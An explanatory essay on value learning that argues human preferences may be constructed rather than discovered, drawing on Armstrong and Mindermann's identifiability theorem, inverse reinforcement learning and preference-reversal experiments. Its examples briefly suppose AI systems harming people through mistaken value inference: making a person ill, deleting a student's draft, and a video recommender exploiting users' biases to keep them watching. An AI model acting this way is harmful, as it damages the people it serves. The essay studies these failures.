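# Value learning that treats human values as constructed rather than discovered

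## What does it mean to construct a person's values rather than discover them?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want and act on it. AI safety researchers became interested in it because nobody has managed to fully specify in advance what a powerful system should aim for. A value learner instead builds a representation of what people want, using evidence from what they do, what they say, and how they rate its answers.

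Most work in the field treats this representation as an estimate of true values that the person already has. A smaller group of researchers doubts that such definite values exist. People want conflicting things, change their answers when a question is reworded, and have no views about situations they have never imagined. On this view, no fact determines which of these wants are the real ones or how to combine them, so the designers must choose how to turn them into a target. The most complete program of this kind is AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's preference synthesis, which would combine a person's many small and often contradictory preferences into one representation of their values. The most similar work is Charlie Steiner's sequence of posts *Reducing Goodhart*.

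### Rewards, utilities and preferences

A reward function is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number, higher meaning better. In chess the rule is easy to state, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A program can start from that rule and reach superhuman play by trial and error against itself. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning. It searches for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that makes the expected value of

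r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The method takes the rewards as given.

A robot that clears a kitchen table has no such rule to start from, so somebody has to decide how bad it is to throw away a half-finished crossword compared with leaving a dirty plate. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead takes a record of what people do and looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour sensible. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved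 global route quality by 16 to 24%. But several reward functions fit the same trips. A driver who always takes the coast road may love the sea or hate the motorway, and Armstrong has helped to prove that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to determine which reward function is correct.

*Utility function* is the economist's term for the same kind of rule. Rewards in machine learning usually depend on the present state alone, but whether it is right to lend out the car on Friday may depend on a promise made on Monday. If the reward can depend on history too, the choice between the two terms makes no material difference, according to *What is ambitious value learning?*. The same post uses "ambitious" for the attempt to learn a utility function for whatever humans care about, so that an AI could use it to make the world better than people could have made it themselves. Copying human behaviour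 would at best match human performance. An error in the ambitious version would affect everything such an AI did, whereas an error in the Google Maps function only makes a drive duller.

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how to combine them. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want one. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a starker example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what he calls Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Most people would agree, but this conclusion depends on a rule for deciding which of Fred's wants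 count. A different rule, such as going by his strongest present urge, would give a different answer.

### Two meanings of "no true values"

The claim that there are no true values can be about morality or about a person, and the two are easy to confuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims such as "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" purport to report facts, just as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that some moral claims are true. Many realists add that the moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks of them.

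Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes three forms of this view. Some anti-realists hold that moral judgments do not aim at truth, and others that they aim at truth but are never true. The rest accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on us, as a diamond's price does, unlike the fact that it is made of carbon. Constructivists usually belong to this third group. They derive moral truths from the standpoint of people who value things or from a suitable procedure.

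Whether there is a fact about what Nigel himself values is a separate question from whether any moral claim is true. Suppose he promised to help a friend move house and now wants to stay in bed. A moral realist may be certain that he ought to go without knowing whether he cares more about his word or his sleep, or whether that question has an answer. Someone who thinks that no moral claim is true can still accept it as a psychological fact that Nigel prefers tea. Armstrong's and Steiner's programs depend on the claim about persons, that nothing about Nigel, however closely anyone examines him, singles out one consistent set of wants as his. The moral question can return if Nigel wants, among other things, to do what is really right, because an AI that serves him would then have to interpret "really".

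### The teapot and the football match

In a 2017 post, *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong explained what it means for a question to lack this kind of answer. He asked whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Nobody can settle either question beyond dispute. A full search of the solar system might take a century, and a teapot that is there today could fall into the sun before anyone found it. In the match, Diego Maradona scored Argentina's first goal with his hand, but the referee allowed it. England was eliminated, and Argentina went on to win the tournament.

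The two doubts differ in kind. People assume the teapot is either there or not, regardless of who looks, because a probe in the right place at the right time would have settled the question. A probe wouldn't help with the football match, because everyone already knows what happened, including the handball. The open question is whether "won" means the official result or a result within the rules, and Armstrong suggests that even a god would have no further fact to report. The choice should depend on what the definition is for. A bookmaker needs the official result, but a historian of cheating in sport needs a different definition, because one based on the referee's verdict would also count wins in matches where the referee hid the foul.

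Armstrong thinks that proposals for value learning usually treat the football question as if it were the teapot question. They take the form "humans have an underlying true reward R, and here is a procedure P for determining it". But the proposals contain only P, which takes in evidence about a person and outputs a reward function. Anyone who claims that there is also an R has to show that it exists in the way a teapot might.

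Armstrong argues that assuming R exists affects how the designers work, even though the AI runs P in either case. Suppose a woman sets an alarm for a run five mornings a week and switches it off on four of them. A procedure that goes by behaviour will conclude that she prefers sleep. Designers who believe in R, and who notice that she keeps making the plan, will tend to see an inaccurate instrument and try to improve it with more mornings, better sensors and a finer model of tiredness. They may end up very confident that she prefers sleep without having asked whether her plan of the night before defines what she wants better than her conduct at six in the morning. Observing more mornings cannot settle that question. Belief in R therefore hides faults in P, because the designers see every fault as a failure to converge when some are bad definitions.

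Armstrong makes the same argument to moral realists. Even if there is a true R, nobody has yet defined it satisfactorily, and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. So the advice to look at P does not depend on anti-realism of either sort. The evidence that this advice helps is thin. Armstrong reports that he found some of the problems with value-learning algorithms because he was treating R as non-existent, but this is one researcher's account of his own work, and someone who believes in R might have found them too.

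Some would answer that R does exist and is easy to define. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposes ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and calling a utility function "true" if it makes that sequence optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. Another participant objects that the ranking would require many hard judgment calls, and that the "best" way of making them is as obscure an idea as true values. The objection seems right to me on the narrow point that the function is discovered only to the extent that the ranking is.

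Still, not every P is acceptable. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and infers his wishes from the movement of its leaves. Fred would object to calling the output his values, and his objection doesn't depend on a hidden R. Similarly, the diamond's price depends entirely on people, but a buyer can still misjudge it.

How far the field relies on R is hard to measure. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They built the sample outward from four well-known papers, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback, so the last two figures partly reflect how they chose the sample. Using a utility function also doesn't commit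 anyone to R, since Armstrong's own synthesis ends in one. The 79% figure bears more directly on his complaint, because it is hard to check a procedure against a target that nobody has defined. Some papers do assume R openly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tests a learned policy by how well it does on a "hidden ground truth reward function". That is a fair test on an artificial task, where an experimenter can write the reward first and then hide it, but nobody has done that for a living person.

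### From extrapolated volition to constructed preferences

The line of work begins with Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown further together. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky recognised that no "little display" on the back of the neck shows a person's volition, and that somebody has to define the process that works it out. Armstrong worked on that problem in posts from 2017 onward and set out his answer in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and humans supply the assumptions, the definitions and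 the method of synthesis. Steiner wrote a sympathetic reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, and in the early 2020s his own sequence on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. He asks how to make sense of the law if there are no true values for the measure to drift away from. In 2026 the theme reached mainstream machine learning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the human ratings used to train today's chatbots often record opinions that people formed on the spot, or no opinion at all, though they accept that some preferences are genuine and stable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preferences as layered, changing and partly a product of dealing with AI systems. Yet the AI in their formal model still has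 to estimate a person's "true experienced well-being", written R*, which nobody can observe directly, so the model still assumes a true reward, at the level of well-being rather than preferences.

Researchers throughout this work disagree about whether dropping the assumption that people have true values makes value learning more or less workable. Designers who drop it no longer have to find something that may not exist, and they can argue openly about which procedure to use. But they also lose the obvious way to tell that an AI has learned the wrong values, which is to compare them with the right ones.

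## Why can behaviour alone not show what a person values?

A few more trips under different conditions might show whether the driver on the coast road loves the sea or hates the motorway. The problem gets harder if the driver also makes mistakes, because the choice of road then depends on both what the driver wants and how well the driver pursues it. A wrong guess about one can always be offset by a wrong guess about the other, so that together they still predict the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate the two. They also argued that preferring simple explanations does not help.

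### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Write π for a person's policy, which here covers every possible situation, and R for a reward function with values between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains everything that lies between wanting and doing, including intelligence, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

p(R) = π.

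Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's full policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more data can't help. Asking the person doesn't help either, because an answer is another action that π already includes, and people sometimes answer out of politeness or self-deception.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner outputs π when given R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always outputs π. This planner is strange, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out. Without an assumption about the planner, then, behaviour puts no limit on what the person might want.

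Suppose Ana chooses cake over salad at lunch every day, and says every evening that she should have had the salad. At least five accounts of what she values fit what she does and says.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI serving her would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the evening remark is only politeness | Cake above salad | Keep the cake coming |
| Gives too much weight to the next five minutes | Salad above cake | Help her avoid the cake |
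| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep everything as it is |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop her doing whatever she does |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

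Most people would argue about the top two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate. On the greedy account, Ana wanted both to eat the cake and to complain about it, and she has never made a mistake. On the anti-greedy account, she always does what she least wants to do. On the indifferent account, she wants nothing and takes the cake mechanically. All five accounts predict that she will eat the same lunches and make the same complaints.

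A wrong guess can be costly. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem, in which an AI sees only a corrupted version of its reward. For any policy π that the AI might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

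Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose an AI chooses Ana's lunch. If it serves cake, and she values cake at −1 and salad at 1, its regret is 2, which is the maximum. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, it earns 0 on average instead of 1, so its regret is 1. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret. But the bound doesn't imply that the bad case is likely, and it no longer holds under an assumption that excludes the bad reward functions.

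### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Infinitely many rules fit any run of numbers, but most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 because the rule that gives 10 is short. Computer scientists call results like this theorem no-free-lunch theorems, and they usually get around them in the same way, by favouring short explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure shortness by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation.

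Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million symbols long. Any planner and reward that fit her can be turned into a program for her policy by adding a few symbols that run the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million symbols. Each degenerate pair consists of her policy plus a few symbols, such as "output this policy whatever the reward" or "give 1 if the action matches this policy", so it is only slightly longer than the shortest possible fitting pair.

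Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds little length. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then giving it −R produces π again, because the two reversals cancel. If Ana in fact wants to be healthy but has a weakness for cake, her behaviour also fits an account of about the same length in which she wants to be ill, organises her life to avoid illness, and gets closer to it only when there is cake. An AI that believed this account would try to make her ill. Its length gives no reason to reject it, since a program that looks for the smallest number is no longer than one that looks for the largest.

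Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting a program's running time does not rule out the indifferent pair, because that pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ana is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the right account of Ana, and a search for short programs would then find it at once. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which steps like negating a function or turning a policy into a reward add at most a small number c of symbols. They leave it to intuition how small c must be. Given c, they prove that degenerate pairs are among the simplest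 and that a reversed pair is about as simple as the original. They call these two claims semi-formal when stated without c.

The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the account most people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones, and its supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to give the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. An account of Ana's biases therefore depends partly on who gives it. Finally, nobody has found a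 simple method for separating wants from biases, although people have discussed human rationality for thousands of years.

These arguments show that a good account of Ana is complex, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for her behaviour. Her brain might run something like the sensible planner on the sensible reward. Describing that process could then be the shortest way to generate what she does, and the degenerate pairs, which add a few symbols, would be slightly longer. Similarly, the laws of nature and the starting conditions may be the shortest way to write a list of everything that ever happened, even though they contain more than the list does, since we can also use them to work out what would have happened otherwise. The conjecture may still be true, because an evolved brain is unlikely to divide neatly into a planner and a reward. But the reversed pair, which doesn't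 depend on the conjecture, is the firmest part of the simplicity argument.

### What each way round takes for granted

Every method that infers values from behaviour relies on assumptions that do not come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People infer what others want all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples that a learning program needs before it can sort unlabelled ones.

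The standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people are nearly rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. With the planner fixed in this way, behaviour narrows the reward function down to a family. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the family: for any function h of the situation, behaviour cannot tell the reward r(s, a) from

r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s),

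where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, E an average over what might happen next, and β the discount on later rewards. The extra terms only move reward between earlier and later moments. Someone who enjoys setting off for the coast and someone who enjoys arriving may make the same trips until a road closes. Rawat and Rust report that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can reduce the family to a single reward function, apart from an added constant. They also point out that a trivial estimate, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action, fits any behaviour perfectly. This is a close relative of the greedy account of Ana, and it can predict badly once circumstances change.

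However, people are not close to rational in every respect. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A program that attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong model of behaviour still returns a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

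Some kinds of error in a model of human behaviour do more damage than others. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but also found reasonable conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't know this infers that she values packaging. In extreme cases the robot learns the opposite of the true reward. A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two prizes near a hole. A rational person stays away whichever prize is larger, so an observer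 learns nothing about the prizes, but an optimist heads for the larger one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that every realistic model of people will contain some error, so they work out which errors each standard model can tolerate.

Another approach is to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, by first watching people pursue known goals. Rawat and Rust cite work that infers professional tennis players' beliefs about their own serves by assuming they want only to win the game. Shah and colleagues tested the idea on twelve kinds of simulated walker, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some erratic, moving around grids with rewards on seven squares. From 7,000 examples with known rewards, a neural network learned how the walkers planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Acting on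 the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, against 79.7% for a network that modelled the walkers as noisily rational and 67.0% for one that modelled them as perfectly rational.

Learning the planner and rewards together, with no known goals, still earned 86.4% if the network started out near-rational. Without that start it earned 2.6%, roughly as one would expect from the theorem. On perfectly rational walkers, the learned planner earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for an exact model of rationality. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning biases, but on these figures the two are about the same size, and better networks could shrink the loss. A deeper problem is that the method assumes the same biases in every task. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people use different rules of thumb for different tasks.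 For example, a tennis player may serve shrewdly but save too little for retirement.

Giving an AI information about people's biases is also dangerous in itself. Gorman and Armstrong simulated programs that recommend videos to users who gain only from videos that suit their preferences but also fall for tricks such as cliff-hangers. When a program was given both the preferences and the weaknesses and designed to keep people watching, users finished 77% of its videos and were worse off than if they had done something else. Users finished only about 46% of the videos from a program that chose what each of them would most enjoy, but they were better off. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of first learning biases and then working back to values.

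*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that what an observer can learn from a person's choices depends on what it assumes about the person. The paper considers someone who is still finding out which films they like. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn their favourite film, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much they value the other films. To learn that, the observer has to assume that the viewer's choices are noisy in a specific way and that their estimates of how much they like each film converge on the true values.

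*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an observer can tell that a person is biased. Its simulated users choose repeatedly among options that sometimes pay off. A user who notices only three quarters of the wins from an option that pays 80% of the time will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option pays 60% of the time. Classifiers given only the choices did no better than chance. The researchers could detect a different bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing who kept choosing it. Reliable detection took 16 to 27 rounds. This test works only if the user is one of the types in the model, and Biechy and colleagues say nobody should use faked failures on real people.

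An observer could also use evidence other than behaviour. One proposal uses evolutionary history to interpret apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for the environments in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they think is certainly false.

Looking inside the person is more promising than observing behaviour alone. In one example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob, have decided from his confidence that he has the tens, and be letting him win to flatter him. She wants to win the hand in the first case and lose it in the second, but she makes the same move. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she had compared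 the cards or studied Bob's manner. But this assumes that someone knows what the parts of the code stand for, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

### From "behaviour does not settle it" to "no fact settles it"

Even if nothing Ana does can show what she wants, there may still be something that she really wants. The theorem is about evidence, and a fact can exist without leaving a particular kind of evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, takes values to be psychological facts and still accepts that behaviour underdetermines them. In one of his examples, Ben picks up a can of anchovies, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. Few people would say there is no fact about which fish Ben wanted. The theorem also assumes that the human has a reward function and a planner, so it can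 hardly prove that they don't exist.

Armstrong and Mindermann also present their result as a case of Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is". But what Ben wants for lunch seems to be a fact, an "is". The rule applies only if calling something Ben's real want also recommends that others act on it. That may be true when the aim is to build an AI that will serve him, but that claim needs a separate argument.

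Even if behaviour doesn't settle what a person values, some other fact might. An argument that no fact settles it therefore needs a further premise, such as the claim that wanting is nothing more than behaviour. On that view, two accounts of what someone wants don't really disagree if they agree on every possible action. Alice's case counts against this view, because what happens inside her seems to matter to what she wants.

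Even complete knowledge of the brain would plausibly leave open what a person values. Suppose a perfect scan shows that cake excites one circuit in Ana's brain, that thoughts of her health excite another, and that a third weighs the two. An AI with this scan would know why she takes the cake. It would still have to decide whether the third circuit expresses her wants or distorts them, and another scan wouldn't help. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a related contrast. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how people treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it, whereas Armstrong's "preference stance" serves to find out what someone prefers so that others can satisfy it. A failed prediction can correct Dennett's stance, but it can't help choose between two accounts of Ana that predict her equally well.

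Whether brains are like this is partly an empirical question. Neuroscientists might instead find a single store of values that the rest of the brain uses, with errors arising only afterwards. There would then be a fact about what Ana wants, and the theorem would only explain why nobody could infer it from her lunches.

A value learner needs an assumption about the planner whether or not there is a fact about what Ana values. If there is such a fact, the assumption is a hypothesis that could be false; otherwise, it is part of the definition of her values.

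de Font-Reaulx suggests one place to look for the fact. He defines how much a person values an outcome as how the person would judge it on encountering it. This gives a definite answer if Ana would judge the cake the same way however she came across it. If her verdict changes with the order of the menu, the definition gives two answers and no way to choose between them.

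## Do people have settled preferences before anyone asks?

Psychologists have spent more than fifty years measuring how much people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked. If the question only affects how accurately people report what they want, a value learner can get closer to the truth by asking better questions. But if the question helps create the preference, two careful value learners could reach different conclusions about the same person without either making a mistake.

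### Choosing a bet and pricing it

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs like this one. About an hour later the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Choosing the riskier bet and then pricing the safe one higher was rare, and 144 students never did it. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because the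 students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. When the long shot's prize was relatively large, more people priced it above the safe bet, but no more of them chose it. The possible losses changed people's choices but not their prices. The students in this experiment named buying prices instead of selling prices and reversed less often, so the wording of the pricing question also matters.

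The students in these two experiments were not playing for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 customers, including seven casino dealers, finished it with their own money. When players had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher 10% of the time. The experiment also included bets that lost money on average. Players who inflated prices as a bargaining habit, or to keep more bets in play, would have shown fewer reversals on these bets, but the predicted reversals still occurred in 76% of cases. The stakes were modest, since nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents.

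In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by using real payments and controlling for other explanations. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted despite these changes.

A value learner would take many of these people to be cautious if it saw only their choices, and take the same people to be gamblers if it saw only their prices. It could treat pricing as the biased task, but it could as easily treat choosing that way. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1971 that nobody needs to call the behaviour irrational. A year later they wrote that a person's shortcuts may "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", which assumes that he has such a system.

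### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, so they knew which of the two they preferred even though they didn't seem to know what the keyboard was worth to them.

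People might just be unsure how good an unfamiliar keyboard is. To remove that uncertainty, Ariely and colleagues played 132 participants a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. But within each group, people asked for more to hear longer sounds. The averages across all participants were 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute.

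In another experiment, people heard three different sounds, each after a hypothetical offer. For some the offers rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for others they fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the third sound everybody had seen the same three offers, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 for those who had started at 10. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first answer serves as a precedent, and that later answers stay consistent with it. This undermines the obvious check on a value learner of testing whether a person's answers agree with one another, because consistent answers may all follow from an arbitrary first one.

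The size of these effects is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had only very weak effects on the prices people gave for ordinary goods, and none on the prices they gave for bets. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the sounds, they found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how much an irrelevant number usually changes the prices people give.

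Other work suggests that the problem sometimes goes beyond prices. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in three studies that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* reports evidence against one prominent theory of how context shapes value, but also very strong evidence that people value identical gambles differently depending on whether the description brings a real-life setting to mind.

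Asking people for their reasons may not reveal whether they had a settled preference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. Many who missed the swap gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. It suggests that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference, but people may still have had a preference when they first pointed to a face, and the choice was one that few people care much about.

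### The case for preferences that people discover

Plott drew a different lesson from reversals, though he had helped confirm them. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, people facing an unfamiliar task rely on whatever cue is available, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect stable preferences. If that is right, Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects had only begun to learn what they preferred.

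Some evidence supports Plott. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction designed so that honest bids pay best. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and reversals no longer ran mostly in one direction. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined earlier experiments and found that incentives to answer truthfully made a clear difference: with them, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the data "as well as any model possibly could". A value learner might therefore be able to treat inconsistencies about bets as noise.

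But the auction result has another explanation. Five rounds of pricing bets alone did not have the same effect as five rounds of the auction. Ariely and colleagues point out that the bidders in Cox and Grether's auction adjusted their bids to the market price, which depended on what other people had bid. They also ran auctions for their unpleasant sounds, after asking some groups about 10 cents and others about a dollar. With experience, bids converged within each group but not between groups. On average, the winners earned 8 cents per sound in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. An observer who saw only one of these markets could easily have mistaken its price for a discovered preference.

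Direct tests of Plott's hypothesis have not supported it. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recalls a series of experiments he ran with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, in which people's choices often still violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk, even after repeated practice for real money, sometimes in markets.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also objected to Plott's method. Plott wanted economics to explain rational choices and psychology to explain the deviations. Kahneman compared this to studying vision by explaining only illusions and taking accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, but the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If valuing works the same way, then separating a person's biases from a sound process of valuing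 may be a mistake, because one mechanism produces both.

Even if Plott is right about markets, people get little chance to practise many of the choices that matter most for value learning. Someone can buy chocolate every week and learn from each purchase, but few people choose a career or a cancer treatment often enough to discover a preference in his sense.

The case for settled values is stronger when the values are broad. Kanwal and Tran argue that interaction shapes preferences, but they cite research showing that people across cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. These are relatively persistent, though they shift between generations and over a lifetime. They also report that making a choice mostly changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain. So an AI is unlikely to make a devoted parent indifferent by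 asking a badly worded question. But broad values leave many specific choices open. Two people who both care about security and achievement may disagree about whether to leave a safe job, and one person may give either answer depending on which value the question brings to mind.

### What should count when choices conflict?

Economists face much the same problem as value learners when they advise governments on what would make people better off. They traditionally inferred this from people's choices, and have had to decide what to do when those choices conflict.

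In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel keep only the comparisons on which all of a person's choices agree. Roughly, one option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana takes whichever of cake and salad comes first on the menu, but never takes liver when cake or salad is available. Then cake and salad both rank above liver, and neither ranks above the other. A value learner that followed this rule would choose either one over liver for her, but would have no basis for choosing between them. Any rule that ranked more of her options would sometimes have to overrule one of her choices.

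*Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents it as an advantage that this approach needs no unverifiable assumptions about the aims behind people's choices. But someone must still decide which choices to include. If Ana once orders liver because she misread the menu, that one order removes liver from the bottom of her ranking. More data can only remove comparisons between options she has already faced, so an AI that watched her for years might have almost no comparisons left. The rule also can't correct for a mistake that someone makes every time. If Ana always chooses cake over salad and regrets it every evening, the rule still ranks cake above salad.

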